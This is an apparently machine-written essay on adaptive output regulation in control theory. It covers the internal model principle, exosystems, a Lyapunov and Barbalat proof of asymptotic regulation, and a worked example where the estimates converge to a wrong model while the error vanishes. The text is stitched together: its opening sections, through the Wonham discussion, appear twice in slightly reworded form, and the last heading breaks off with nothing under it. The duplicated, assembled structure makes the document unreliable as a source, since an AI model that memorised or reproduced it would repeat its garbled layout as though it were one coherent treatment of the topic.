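# Asymptotic regulation without correct identification of the exosystem

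## Regulation, exosystems and what it means to identify one

Output regulation is the control theory problem of holding an output of a machine or process at its target while outside signals push it away. When engineers do not know the system that generates those signals, they often use an adaptive regulator, a controller that contains an adjustable model of that system and corrects the model's coefficients while it runs. Such a regulator can bring its error to zero even when those coefficients are wrong, and control theorists have worked out in some detail when this happens. Their results bear on the common inference, now also made about AI systems, that a system that performs well must contain an accurate model of its surroundings.

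Vibration control is a typical application. Landau, Castellanos Silva and colleagues (2013), in *An Active Vibration Control System as a Benchmark on Adaptive Regulation*, describe a test bed in Grenoble where a shaker produces one, two or three vibrations at frequencies between 50 and 95 hertz, and a moving-magnet actuator has to cancel them. The controller measures only the residual force, meaning the vibration that still gets through, and receives neither the frequencies nor a signal from the source. The specification was a reduction of at least 40 decibels at each disturbance frequency (a hundredfold cut in amplitude) and a transient of no more than two seconds. Seven entries competed, and with three simultaneous vibrations the best scored about 98 per cent on the steady-state index on the real hardware. The organisers scored residual force, speed of response and computing time, but not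 whether a controller found the right frequencies.

### Plant, exosystem and required input

The plant is the system under control, which on the test bed means everything between the actuator's command and the force sensor. The exosystem is the autonomous system, outside the controller's reach, that generates the disturbances and the reference signals. In the linear case the whole arrangement is

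dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Pw
e = Cx + Qw
dw/dt = Sw

where x is the state of the plant, u the control signal, w the state of the exosystem and e the tracking error, the difference between the regulated output and its target. Neither u nor x appears in the last line, so nothing the controller does can alter w. The matrix S fixes which frequencies the exosystem can produce; its initial state w(0) fixes their amplitudes and phases.

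*Parameter Convergence with an Adaptive Output Regulation Problem* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2008) makes the usual assumption that the eigenvalues of S are distinct and have zero real parts. Every signal from the exosystem is then a sum of finitely many sinusoids. A pair of eigenvalues ±jω contributes a sinusoid of frequency ω, and an eigenvalue at zero contributes a constant. The assumption is only mildly restrictive, because a decaying component would disappear on its own and a growing one would in general require ever larger control signals.

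Asymptotic regulation means that all signals stay bounded and e(t) tends to zero. Real equipment, with noise and imperfect models, usually achieves a weaker result in which the error ends up below some acceptable bound. Bin, Bernard and Marconi (2020) call this approximate regulation in *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*.

For the error to be exactly zero, the control signal has to take one particular form, the required input r(t). An exercise in the KTH lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle* makes a good illustration. The plant is

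dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + bu + dw₁

with an unknown constant disturbance w₁, and x₁ has to follow β sin(ωt). Put x₁ = β sin(ωt) into the equations and solve for u:

r(t) = −[β(ω² + a₁) sin(ωt) + a₂βω cos(ωt) + dw₁] / b

The plant's coefficients affect the amplitude and phase of every term but not the frequencies, which are ω and zero for any values of a₁, a₂ and b. An engineer who is unsure of the plant is therefore unsure how large r(t) is, but its frequencies depend only on the exosystem, at least when the plant is linear.

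### Why a controller at zero error must produce the signal itself

The difficulty appears even with a single sinusoidal disturbance d(t) = A sin(ωt + φ), as in the plant dx/dt = −x + u + d(t) with error e = x. If e is zero at all times, then x and dx/dt are also zero, so the required input is r(t) = −d(t) = −A sin(ωt + φ).

The controller measures only the error e. To keep e at zero, it must output a sinusoid of amplitude A while its input is zero. A proportional controller, u = −ke, cannot do this, because its output is zero whenever the error is. An error of amplitude A/√((1 + k)² + ω²) therefore persists and sustains the control signal. A larger gain k shrinks this error but never removes it, which was the general situation in classical feedback design, as Wonham (2018) recalls in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*.

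The sinusoid has to come from inside the controller. A harmonic oscillator can supply it:

dη₁/dt = η₂
dη₂/dt = −ω²η₁ + e
u = −gη₂, with g > 0

With e = 0 the oscillator runs freely and u is a sinusoid of frequency ω, whose amplitude and phase depend on the oscillator's state. Any remaining error pushes that state, and goes on pushing it until u coincides with r(t). The transfer function from d to e confirms that the process converges:

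(s² + ω²) / (s³ + s² + (ω² + g)s + ω²)

The numerator is zero at s = ±jω, so a disturbance of frequency ω causes no steady-state error. The loop is stable for every positive g by the Routh–Hurwitz test.

The oscillator is an internal model, the part of a controller that can generate the required input by itself when the error is zero. For a constant disturbance (ω = 0), an integrator, such as the "I" term in a PID controller, is an internal model. The reasoning about zero error does not depend on linearity. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) apply it to a general nonlinear controller that measures only the error. The controller's steady-state motion must satisfy the controller's own equations with the error set to zero, and its output along that motion must equal the required input.

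### The internal model principle

A controller with an oscillator can work, and Wonham and Francis (1976) established in *The internal model principle of control theory* when a controller must contain such a model. They assume that the plant, controller and exosystem are linear with constant coefficients, that the closed loop is stable, and that regulation survives small changes in the plant's parameters while the controller stays the same. Under these conditions, the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and its feedback path must contain "a suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics that generate the outside signals.

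"Reduplicated" refers to plants with several regulated outputs. In the modern form given in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014), a stabilising controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains p copies of the exosystem's dynamics, where p is the number of regulated outputs.

The condition about changes in the plant matters most. If the plant above becomes dx/dt = −ax + bu + d(t), the oscillator controller still brings the error to zero for every positive a and b, with no redesign. The required input is now −d(t)/b, and the oscillator settles at a different amplitude. A controller that measures the disturbance with a separate sensor and sets u = −d(t) also achieves zero error when b = 1, and it contains no oscillator. But if b drifts to 1.1, a tenth of the disturbance gets through. Bin, Huang and colleagues give a simpler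 counterexample, a system whose output is constant whatever the input. It regulates perfectly without containing a model, so zero error on its own implies nothing about what is inside a system.

Wonham's 2018 note reaches the same conclusion by assuming feedback structure instead of robustness. It works with plain sets and functions and assumes that the controller evolves on its own whenever the error is zero. The other main premise is detectability, which means that the exosystem's state can be worked out from the sequence of controller states. Given stability and perfect regulation, the controller then contains a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics. If detectability fails, one can replace the exosystem with its "observable factor", the part that leaves a trace in the controller, and the conclusion holds only for that part. I would not treat such a theorem as evidence about components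 that leave no trace.

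## Regulation, exosystems and what it means to identify one

Output regulation is the control theory problem of holding an output of a machine or process at its target while outside signals push it away. When engineers do not know the system that generates those signals, they often use an adaptive regulator, a controller that contains an adjustable model of that system and corrects the model's coefficients while it runs. Such a regulator can bring its error to zero even when the coefficients are wrong. Control theorists have worked out in some detail when this happens. Their results bear on a wider habit of inferring that a system must contain an accurate model of its surroundings because it performs well. People now make this inference about AI systems too.

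Vibration control is a typical application. *An Active Vibration Control System as a Benchmark on Adaptive Regulation* (Landau, Castellanos Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes a test bed in Grenoble on which a shaker produces one, two or three vibrations at frequencies between 50 and 95 hertz, and an actuator with a moving magnet has to cancel them. The controller measures only the residual force, which is the vibration that still gets through. It receives neither the frequencies nor a signal from the source. The target was a reduction of at least 40 decibels at each disturbance frequency (a hundredfold cut in amplitude), with the transient over within two seconds. Seven entries competed, and the best scored about 98 per cent on the steady-state index with three simultaneous vibrations on the real hardware. The organisers scored residual force, speed of response and computing time, but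 not whether a controller found the right frequencies.

### Plant, exosystem and required input

The plant is the system under control, which on the test bed means everything between the actuator's command and the force sensor. The exosystem is the autonomous system, outside the controller's reach, that generates the disturbances and the reference signals. In the linear case the whole arrangement is

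dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Pw

e = Cx + Qw

dw/dt = Sw

where x is the state of the plant, u the control signal, w the state of the exosystem and e the tracking error, the difference between the regulated output and its target. Neither u nor x appears in the last line, so nothing the controller does can alter w. The matrix S fixes which frequencies the exosystem can produce; its initial state w(0) fixes their amplitudes and phases.

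*Parameter Convergence with an Adaptive Output Regulation Problem* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2008) makes the usual assumption that the eigenvalues of S are distinct and have zero real parts. Every signal from the exosystem is then a sum of finitely many sinusoids. A pair of eigenvalues ±jω contributes a sinusoid of frequency ω, and an eigenvalue at zero contributes a constant. The assumption is only mildly restrictive, because a decaying component would disappear without any help from the controller, and a growing one would in general require ever larger control signals.

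Asymptotic regulation means that all signals stay bounded and the error e(t) tends to zero. Because of noise and imperfect models, real equipment usually achieves only a weaker result, in which the error ends up below some acceptable bound. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (Bin, Bernard and Marconi, 2020) calls this approximate regulation.

For the error to be exactly zero, the control signal has to take one particular form, the required input r(t). An example from *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, shows what it looks like. The plant is

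dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + bu + dw₁

with an unknown constant disturbance w₁, and x₁ has to follow β sin(ωt). Put x₁ = β sin(ωt) into the equations and solve for u:

r(t) = −[β(ω² + a₁) sin(ωt) + a₂βω cos(ωt) + dw₁] / b

The plant's coefficients a₁, a₂ and b affect the size of every term, but they cannot add frequencies other than ω and zero. An engineer who is unsure of the plant is therefore unsure how large r(t) is, but can still determine its possible frequencies from the exosystem alone, at least as long as the plant is linear.

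### Why a controller at zero error must produce the signal itself

The difficulty already appears with the plant dx/dt = −x + u + d(t), where the error is e = x and the disturbance is a single sinusoid, d(t) = A sin(ωt + φ). If e is zero at all times, then x and dx/dt are also zero, so the required input u is r(t) = −d(t) = −A sin(ωt + φ).

The controller measures only e. When the error is zero, the controller's input is zero, but its output must still be a sinusoid of amplitude A. A proportional controller, u = −ke, cannot produce that output because its output is zero whenever the error is. An error of amplitude A/√((1 + k)² + ω²) therefore persists and drives the control signal. A larger gain k shrinks this error but never removes it. Wonham (2018) recalls in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that this was the general situation in classical feedback design.

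The sinusoid has to come from inside the controller. A harmonic oscillator can supply it:

dη₁/dt = η₂

dη₂/dt = −ω²η₁ + e

u = −gη₂, with g > 0

With e = 0 the oscillator runs freely and u is a sinusoid of frequency ω, whose amplitude and phase depend on the oscillator's state. Any remaining error pushes that state, and goes on pushing it until u coincides with r(t). The transfer function from d to e confirms that the process converges:

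(s² + ω²) / (s³ + s² + (ω² + g)s + ω²)

The numerator vanishes at s = ±jω, so a disturbance of frequency ω leaves no steady-state error. The loop is stable for every positive g by the Routh–Hurwitz test.

The oscillator is an internal model, the part of a controller that can generate the required input by itself when the error is zero. For a constant disturbance, an integrator is enough, such as the "I" in a PID controller. The reasoning about zero error does not depend on linearity. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a general nonlinear controller that measures only the error. The controller's steady-state motion must satisfy the controller's equations with the error set to zero, and its output along that motion must equal the required input.

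### The internal model principle

In *The internal model principle of control theory*, Wonham and Francis (1976) showed when a controller must contain an internal model, such as an oscillator, to achieve regulation. Their result assumes that the plant, controller and exosystem are linear with constant coefficients, that the closed loop is stable, and that regulation survives small changes in the plant's parameters while the controller stays the same. Under these conditions, the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and its feedback path must contain "a suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics that generate the outside signals.

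The exosystem model is "reduplicated" when the plant has several regulated outputs. In the modern form given in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014), a stabilising controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains p copies of the exosystem's dynamics, where p is the number of regulated outputs.

Zero error implies nothing about what is inside a system without some further premise, and the most important premise here is that regulation still works when the plant changes. Suppose the plant above becomes dx/dt = −ax + bu + d(t). The oscillator controller still brings the error to zero for every positive a and b without redesign. The required input is now −d(t)/b, so the oscillator settles at a different amplitude. A controller that measures the disturbance with a separate sensor and sets u = −d(t) also achieves zero error when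 b = 1, and it contains no oscillator. But if b drifts to 1.1, a tenth of the disturbance gets through. In their review, Bin and colleagues give a simpler counterexample, a system whose output is constant whatever the input, which regulates perfectly but contains no model.

Wonham's note of 2018 offers another route to the conclusion, in which feedback structure takes the place of robustness. Wonham works with plain sets and functions and assumes that the controller evolves on its own whenever the error is zero. The other distinctive premise is detectability: from the sequence of controller states one could work out the state of the exosystem. Given stability and perfect regulation, the controller then contains a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics. Where detectability fails, one can replace the exosystem by its "observable factor", the part that leaves some trace in the controller,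 and the conclusion holds for that part only. (The good regulator theorem of cybernetics, which people often cite in the same breath, is a separate result with other premises.)

Biologists use the internal model principle to infer structure from behaviour. The bacterium *E. coli* adapts to any constant background concentration of an attractant, which suggests looking for an integrator, and the methylation state of a receptor serves as one. If a system regulates against every signal in some class, biologists can infer that it contains a subsystem able to generate every signal in that class. Seeing the system regulate against only one signal is a much weaker premise for that inference.

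### Why an unknown frequency calls for adaptation

The oscillator controller works because its frequency equals that of the disturbance. If the controller is set to 1 rad/s with g = 1 and the disturbance is at 1.01 rad/s, the transfer function of the mismatched loop gives a steady error of about 2 per cent of A; at 1.1 rad/s, the error is about 23 per cent. *Adaptive Output Regulation for Linear Systems via Discrete-Time Identifiers* (Bin, Marconi and Teel, 2019) makes the general point that the fixed linear regulator tolerates arbitrarily large changes in the plant, provided the loop remains linear and stable, but has no robustness to even arbitrarily small changes in the exosystem. Adding more fixed oscillators is a poor remedy, since each cancels exactly one frequency and the unknown frequency can lie anywhere in an interval.

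The internal model therefore needs adjustable coefficients, and is called adaptive. In the design by Bin, Marconi and Teel, a polynomial of degree d defines the model's dynamics, and a least-squares routine updates its coefficients from measurements. Here d is any known upper bound on the dimension of the exosystem, so the designer needs to know a limit on the number of sinusoids but not their frequencies. Landau and colleagues call this setting adaptive regulation to distinguish it from classical adaptive control, where the plant is unknown.

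The 1976 theorem does not directly cover adaptive controllers. They are nonlinear because their coefficients change and multiply other changing quantities, and Wonham lists adaptation and learning among the open questions. The elementary argument still applies to them. When the error is zero, the controller's output must equal r(t), regardless of how the controller generates it.

### Zero error, settled estimates, correct estimates

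Three claims about an adaptive regulator are easily confused. The first is that the tracking error tends to zero. The second is that the estimated coefficients θ̂(t) converge to some constant. The third, which is stronger than the second, is that θ̂(t) converges to the coefficients θ of the true exosystem, and only this should be called identification.

Liu, Chen and Huang prove that, for their class of nonlinear plants, the error tends to zero whether or not the estimates are correct. They also prove that the rate of change of the estimates tends to zero, but this does not imply that the estimates converge. For example, the slope of sin(ln(1 + t)) tends to zero, but the function keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, more and more slowly. An estimate that does converge may converge to the wrong value. In designs of this type, error signals drive the updates, so the updates stop once those signals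 have died away, even if the estimated coefficients are wrong.

Some designs need identification more than others. Bin, Marconi and Teel's guarantee of zero error relies on persistence of excitation, which roughly means that the signals vary enough to determine the coefficients. By contrast, Liu, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems*, claim asymptotic regulation "without performing model identification" for a linear plant and exosystem that are both fully unknown.

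### An example with two frequencies

A small example is enough to follow these distinctions through. Let the exosystem consist of two oscillators, one at 1 rad/s and one at 2 rad/s, so that S is a 4 × 4 matrix with eigenvalues ±j and ±2j. Its characteristic polynomial is

(s² + 1)(s² + 4) = s⁴ + 5s² + 4

The 2 rad/s oscillator starts with zero state and stays there because it has no external input. For the first-order plant used earlier, the required input is r(t) = −A sin(t + φ).

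A frequency is active if the required input contains it with non-zero amplitude. Here 1 rad/s is active and 2 rad/s is not. The definition refers to the required input because its frequencies can differ from the exosystem's. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the exosystem produces a single frequency σ, but the plant contains a cubic term, and the cube of a sinusoid includes its third harmonic. Both σ and 3σ are therefore active, and the controller has to produce both.

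The controller in the running example has the model

s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂

with two coefficients to estimate. Odd powers of s do not occur, because the model stands for undamped sinusoids. It has room for two frequencies and only one is active, so the exosystem is over-modelled; with one active frequency and room for one it would be exactly modelled, and with more active frequencies than room, under-modelled. The difference shows in the speed of convergence. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) report results by Marino and Tomei for a class of linear plants in which the error vanishes exponentially under exact modelling, whereas over-modelling leaves only the guarantee that it vanishes eventually.

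Identification in this example would mean that the estimates converge to (5, 4). A fixed controller that had to regulate against this exosystem from every initial state would need both frequencies in its model, since most initial states excite both oscillators. An adaptive controller can finish each run with different coefficients, and in this run it needs only a model that can generate a sinusoid at 1 rad/s. Suppose its estimates converge to (10, 9). The polynomial s⁴ + 10s² + 9 factors into (s² + 1)(s² + 9), which models an exosystem with frequencies of 1 and 3 rad/s. This model does not match the true exosystem, but it can still generate r(t) exactly.

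## Designing an adaptive regulator and proving that its error vanishes

A complete adaptive regulator, able to settle on a wrong model such as s⁴ + 10s² + 9, fits in four equations with its plant:

de/dt = u − r(t)  (plant)

dη/dt = Mη + Nu  (internal model)

u = −ke + Ψ̂η  (control)

dΨ̂/dt = −γeηᵀ  (adaptation)

The plant is the first-order plant of the earlier examples without its damping term, so the error e changes only when the control signal u differs from the required input r(t). The controller has access to e and its own output u, but not to r. It stores a vector η of filter states and a row vector Ψ̂ of estimated coefficients. The designer picks the matrices M and N, a positive feedback gain k and a positive adaptation rate γ. Liu, Chen and Huang use the same kind of filter for a much larger class of nonlinear plants, and the proof below is essentially theirs, reduced to the simplest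 case.

### What each equation does

The matrix M is stable, meaning that its eigenvalues all have negative real parts, and N lets u influence every filter state. For the running example, with its room for two frequencies, a chain of four states will do. Each of the first three states has the next one as its derivative, and the last obeys

dη₄/dt = −η₁ − 4η₂ − 6η₃ − 4η₄ + u

The characteristic polynomial of this filter is (s + 1)⁴ = s⁴ + 4s³ + 6s² + 4s + 1.

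A stable filter looks like a strange choice for an internal model, since its state dies away if nothing drives it. But its input is u, and u contains the filter's own state. When the error is zero, u = Ψ̂η and the filter equation becomes

dη/dt = (M + NΨ̂)η

which can oscillate for ever. Take Ψ̂ = (1 − θ̂₂, 4, 6 − θ̂₁, 4). The characteristic polynomial of M + NΨ̂ is then s⁴ + θ̂₁s² + θ̂₂, exactly the model of the running example. The second and fourth entries can stay fixed at 4, so the controller has two numbers to adapt. The advantage over the plain oscillator of the previous section is that the unknown coefficients now appear in one place only, where they multiply signals that the controller already has.

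In the control law, −ke is ordinary proportional feedback and Ψ̂η is the controller's current estimate of the required input. The regressor η is the vector of filter states that the unknown coefficients multiply. If e is positive, u has been too large, and the adaptation law changes Ψ̂ in the direction that lowers Ψ̂η. Each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to the error and to the filter state it multiplies.

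### Why a correct set of coefficients exists

Suppose that someone could feed the filter with r instead of u and had been doing so for ever. Its state would be the steady response

η*(t) = ∫ exp(M(t − τ)) N r(τ) dτ, from τ = −∞ to t

which satisfies dη*/dt = Mη* + Nr. The proof needs a constant row vector Ψ with r = Ψη*. To find one, write the required input as the output of a generator, dξ/dt = Φξ with r = Γξ, and look for a matrix T such that η* = Tξ. Substitution gives

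TΦ = MT + NΓ

This Sylvester equation has exactly one solution T, because the eigenvalues of M lie strictly in the left half-plane and those of Φ lie on the imaginary axis. If the generator's state is observable from r and the filter has the same number of states as the generator, T is also invertible, and Ψ = ΓT⁻¹.

In the running example, Ψ can be found without solving for T. With r = Ψη*, the steady response obeys dη*/dt = (M + NΨ)η*, so M + NΨ must have the exosystem's polynomial s⁴ + 5s² + 4. Matching coefficients gives Ψ = (−3, 4, 1, 4). One can check this on the signal actually present, a sinusoid at 1 rad/s. At that frequency (s + 1)⁴ = (1 + j)⁴ = −4, so the first filter state is −r/4. The third state is the second derivative of the first, r/4, and the fourth is the negative of the second, so their terms in Ψη* cancel. This leaves Ψη* = 3r/4 + r/4 = r.

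This step requires two filter states for each frequency in r, and one more if r contains a constant. The proof still holds with extra states. With too few, no Ψ reproduces r, and the controller cannot generate all of r at zero error. For this case, Marino and Tomei (2008), in *Adaptive Regulator for Uncertain Linear Minimum Phase Systems with Unknown Undermodeled Exosystems*, prove that the error falls exponentially to a residual level that depends on the omitted sinusoids. They simulate one controller with enough states for two frequencies. Three frequencies are active for the first 50 seconds, two for the next 50 and one after that, so the controller has too few states at first, then exactly enough, then more than it needs.

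### The Lyapunov argument

A Lyapunov function is a non-negative quantity, comparable to stored energy, that never increases as the system runs. Finding one for the regulator takes a change of variables. The obvious variable, η − η*, is awkward because its equation contains N(u − r). But u − r is de/dt, so subtracting Ne removes it. Define

η̃ = η − η* − Ne

Ψ̃ = Ψ̂ − Ψ

where Ψ̃ is the coefficient error. Differentiating η̃ gives

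dη̃/dt = Mη̃ + MNe

For the error equation, substitute r = Ψη* and η* = η − η̃ − Ne into de/dt = −ke + Ψ̂η − r. The result is

de/dt = −(k − ΨN)e + Ψη̃ + Ψ̃η

The coefficient error now appears in a single term, Ψ̃η. As M is stable, there is a positive definite matrix P with PM + MᵀP = −I. For some positive weight h, take

V = ½e² + hη̃ᵀPη̃ + ‖Ψ̃‖²/(2γ)

The controller could not compute V, because V contains the unknown Ψ, but it does not have to: V exists only on paper.

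The coefficient error enters the derivative of V twice. The term ½e² contributes e·de/dt, which includes eΨ̃η. The last term contributes Ψ̃(dΨ̂/dt)ᵀ/γ, and with the adaptation law this is −eΨ̃η. The two cancel exactly, whatever the signals are doing and whatever the value of k. (A designer who did not know the adaptation law could derive it by asking which update makes them cancel.) What remains is

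dV/dt = −(k − ΨN)e² + e(Ψ + 2hNᵀMᵀP)η̃ − h‖η̃‖²

The middle term can have either sign, and this is where the size of k matters. If

k > ΨN + ‖Ψ + 2hNᵀMᵀP‖²/(4h)

the two negative terms outweigh it, and there is a positive constant c such that

dV/dt ≤ −c(e² + ‖η̃‖²)

For the running example, with the most favourable h, the condition becomes k > 16.6. This is sufficient but generally far from necessary. If the coefficients were correct and fixed, the loop would be stable for any k above about 0.46, by the Routh–Hurwitz test. Marino and Tomei simulate a different plant with k = 5 and an adaptation rate of 1000.

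The condition on k involves the unknown Ψ, so a designer needs at least a bound on Ψ, which follows from a known range of frequencies. Marino and Tomei compute a lower limit for k from such bounds. Liu, Chen and Huang avoid needing a bound by increasing the gain in response to the error. For the simple plant, their rule amounts to dk/dt = e². The proof adds ½(k − k̄)² to V, where k̄ is any constant above the threshold and the designer need not know its value. This term contributes (k − k̄)e² to the derivative, which replaces k by k̄ in the expression above. The gain rises while there is error, but V stays bounded and therefore so does k.

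The adaptation rate γ has no such threshold, and the proof works for every positive value. It does affect what the proof guarantees about the estimates. Since V never exceeds its initial value,

‖Ψ̃(t)‖² ≤ ‖Ψ̃(0)‖² + γ(e(0)² + 2hη̃(0)ᵀPη̃(0))

A faster adaptation rate thus allows the estimates to wander further from the truth than where they began.

### Barbalat's lemma and the three conclusions

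Integrating the inequality for dV/dt shows that e² + ‖η̃‖² has a finite integral over all time, at most V(0)/c. This does not yet prove that the error vanishes, because a non-negative function can have a finite integral without tending to zero if it keeps having ever narrower spikes. Barbalat's lemma excludes this for functions with bounded slope. With a bounded slope, a spike of a given height has a minimum width and therefore a minimum area, so infinitely many such spikes would make the integral infinite.

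The lemma requires the slopes de/dt and dη̃/dt to be bounded. V does not increase, so e, η̃ and Ψ̂ stay bounded. The steady response η* is bounded because it is a sum of sinusoids. So η and u are bounded, which makes de/dt and dη̃/dt bounded too. The lemma then gives e → 0 and η̃ → 0, which proves asymptotic regulation.

Two further conclusions concern the estimates. The adaptation law is dΨ̂/dt = −γeηᵀ, and since e tends to zero while η stays bounded, dΨ̂/dt tends to zero as well. For the other conclusion, use the lemma again, this time on de/dt. Its integral converges because e has a limit, and its slope is bounded, so de/dt → 0. In the error equation every term except Ψ̃η is now known to vanish, so Ψ̃η must vanish too. And because η approaches η*,

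(Ψ̂ − Ψ)η* → 0

Liu, Chen and Huang obtain this last property for their nonlinear plants too.

### Where the proof stops

The product of the coefficient error Ψ̂ − Ψ with η* has to vanish, but nothing in the argument makes the coefficient error itself tend to zero. The coefficient error cancelled from dV/dt, which made the proof possible without knowledge of Ψ but left no term that would force that error down.

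The estimates (10, 9) from the previous section can stay wrong while the regulation error is zero. They correspond to Ψ̂ = (−8, 4, −4, 4), so the coefficient error is (−5, 0, −5, 0). The first and third entries of η* are −r/4 and r/4, so the product of the coefficient error and η* is 5r/4 − 5r/4 = 0. If the regulator starts with these estimates, e = 0 and η = η*, all four equations are satisfied. The estimates then never change, e remains zero, and V stays at 25/γ.

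The proof requires only a vector Ψ with r = Ψη*, which need not come from the true exosystem. Both the true vector, (−3, 4, 1, 4), and a wrong one, (−8, 4, −4, 4), satisfy this equation. Every step of the proof still holds if V is defined with the wrong vector, and the required gain is then 15.8. With k = 17, both versions of V decrease along the same run, so the proof cannot establish convergence to either vector.

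In this small example, the double argument also shows that the estimates converge. Each version of V has a limit and its other terms vanish, so the distance from Ψ̂ to each of the two vectors also has a limit. Together, these two limits determine the limiting position of Ψ̂ along the line through the vectors. The third conclusion, (Ψ̂ − Ψ)η* → 0, implies that Ψ̂ approaches that line. Ψ̂ therefore converges to a constant, but the proof does not determine its value, which can depend on the starting point.

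Even estimates that start at their correct values can move away from them. Suppose Ψ̂(0) = Ψ but e(0) is not zero, perhaps because the plant was out of position when someone switched the controller on. Unless the filter states it uses are zero, the adaptation law immediately changes the estimates, because it responds to error from any cause, including error that the feedback term −ke would have removed on its own.

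The argument also gives no rate of convergence, since Barbalat's lemma only establishes that a limit exists. Marino and Tomei's proof shows why they lose the exponential rate when they over-model. Under exact modelling, the signals are rich enough to reveal an error in any of the coefficients, so they can add a term to the Lyapunov function that makes the coefficient error appear in its derivative. When the model has surplus frequencies, that term is unavailable, and they return to the original V and Barbalat's lemma. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012) observe in *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation* that several earlier papers already imply that the error can vanish without every frequency of the exosystem being active, whereas estimating all the frequencies requires every one to be active.

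### How the design developed

Researchers sought to avoid conditions on the signals before the filter used here was introduced. *A Stable Adaptive Implementation of the Internal Model Principle* (1992) presents an adaptive controller for linear systems and modifies the estimation algorithm so that global convergence does not require persistence of excitation. Nikiforov's *Adaptive controller rejecting uncertain deterministic disturbances in SISO systems* (1997) achieves asymptotic tracking for linear plants when the order of the exosystem is known but its parameters are not. Later work usually cites Nikiforov's 1998 paper on nonlinear tracking as the source of the stable filter with adjustable output coefficients.

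Serrani, Isidori and Marconi (2001), in *Semi-global nonlinear output regulation with adaptive internal model*, brought the idea into nonlinear regulation theory. Their controller connects a robust stabiliser in parallel with an internal model tuned by an adaptation law. The terms −ke and Ψ̂η in the control law above have the same two roles. "Semi-global" means that the designer can choose any bounded set of starting conditions and then find a controller that works for all of them, though perhaps not for conditions outside the set. Isidori, Marconi and Praly credit this paper with much of the later interest in the problem.

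Marino and Tomei (2003), in *Output regulation for linear systems via adaptive internal model*, instead assume that the plant and the number of frequencies are known, and that all the frequencies are active. Under these assumptions, their frequency estimates converge exponentially to the true values. Their method relies on an adaptive observer, which estimates unmeasured states and unknown parameters at the same time. Delli Priscoli, Marconi and Isidori (2004), in *Adaptive Observers as Nonlinear Internal Models*, apply adaptive observers to nonlinear regulation.

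From 2005, Marino and Tomei worked on a direct design that requires only an upper bound on the number of frequencies, not their values or exact number. They extended it to uncertain plants in 2006 and to exosystems of any finite order in 2008, including those with more active frequencies than the controller can model. Over these years, the regulator no longer had to identify the exosystem, but the allowed plants were more restricted.

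Some later designs remove the adaptation law altogether. Isidori, Marconi and Praly build a fixed nonlinear internal model with 4m states for up to m frequencies, so it has eight states where the filter above has four. Its error decays exponentially for suitable plants, even when the model allows for more frequencies than are active. Lu, Guay and colleagues (2025), in *Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, are motivated by a weakness in the Lyapunov argument. In adaptive designs the derivative of V is usually only semi-definite, so it can be zero while the coefficient error is not. They compute the required input as a fixed nonlinear function of the states of an enlarged filter. This leaves no coefficient estimates to drift, and they can construct a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases. But they assume that all the frequencies the model allows for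 are active.

### The restriction to minimum-phase plants

The plant de/dt = u − r has no state besides the error. Most plants have other internal states, which must stay bounded while the regulator holds e at zero. If these states settle without further control, the plant is minimum-phase. A linear plant is minimum-phase if all zeros of its transfer function have negative real parts. Liu, Chen and Huang make an assumption of this kind, which lets them add another quadratic term to V for the internal states.

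Without the assumption the proof breaks down at the choice of k. Consider a plant with transfer function (1 − s)/(s + 1)², which has a zero at s = +1. Under proportional feedback u = −ke the closed-loop polynomial is

s² + (2 − k)s + 1 + k

and the loop is unstable for every k above 2. Reversing the sign of the feedback makes matters worse, because the limit falls to 1. The Lyapunov argument relies on being able to raise k until it outweighs everything else, and for such a plant no sufficiently large gain is safe.

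A minimum-phase plant can still be difficult to regulate if u affects the error only through several integrations, but this difficulty has standard remedies. Isidori, Marconi and Praly combine the error with estimates of its derivatives to reduce the problem to the first-order form used here. Designers also have to know the sign of the control's effect on the error, since otherwise the adaptation law could correct in the wrong direction.

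Dropping the minimum-phase assumption requires knowledge of the plant. Marino and Santosuosso (2011), in *Global exponential regulation of discrete time linear systems*, separate the two tasks that the simple regulator performs with one error signal. A conventional controller stabilises the plant, while a second algorithm detects how many sinusoids are active, estimates their frequencies and reconstructs the disturbance. Only an upper bound on the number of sinusoids has to be known, and the error vanishes exponentially. But they call exact knowledge of the plant's parameters "crucial" to the disturbance estimate.

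Li and Weiss (2026), in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems*, also assume a known linear plant, which may be unstable or non-minimum-phase, and they allow for random noise in the plant and in the measurement. An observer subtracts the effect of the controller's output from the measured error. The remaining signal depends on the exosystem and the noise but not on u, so the controller can keep changing without disturbing the estimation. A Fourier procedure then searches a known frequency band for peaks in this signal, using blocks of time that are each twice as long as the last. In the long run it finds the correct number of active frequencies and their values. Without noise, the error tends to zero if the design's limit on the controller's gains is large enough. With noise, only the mean of the error tends to zero. In the running example, the procedure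 would find 1 rad/s but not 2 rad/s, because 2 rad/s leaves no trace in the signal.

Data can also replace knowledge of the plant. Liu, Wang and Yi assume only that the orders of the plant and the exosystem are known, but they require recordings from an earlier experiment that were varied enough to pass a rank test. They too need persistence of excitation while the regulator runs. Their claim to avoid model identification needs qualifying, because the regulator contains an identifier that updates estimates of the exosystem's coefficients online, and the guarantee of zero error depends on those updates.

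These designs for more general plants achieve zero error by estimating the active frequencies correctly. Zero error is therefore much better evidence that those frequencies have been identified in these designs than in the minimum-phase design.

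## Working out which estimates give zero error

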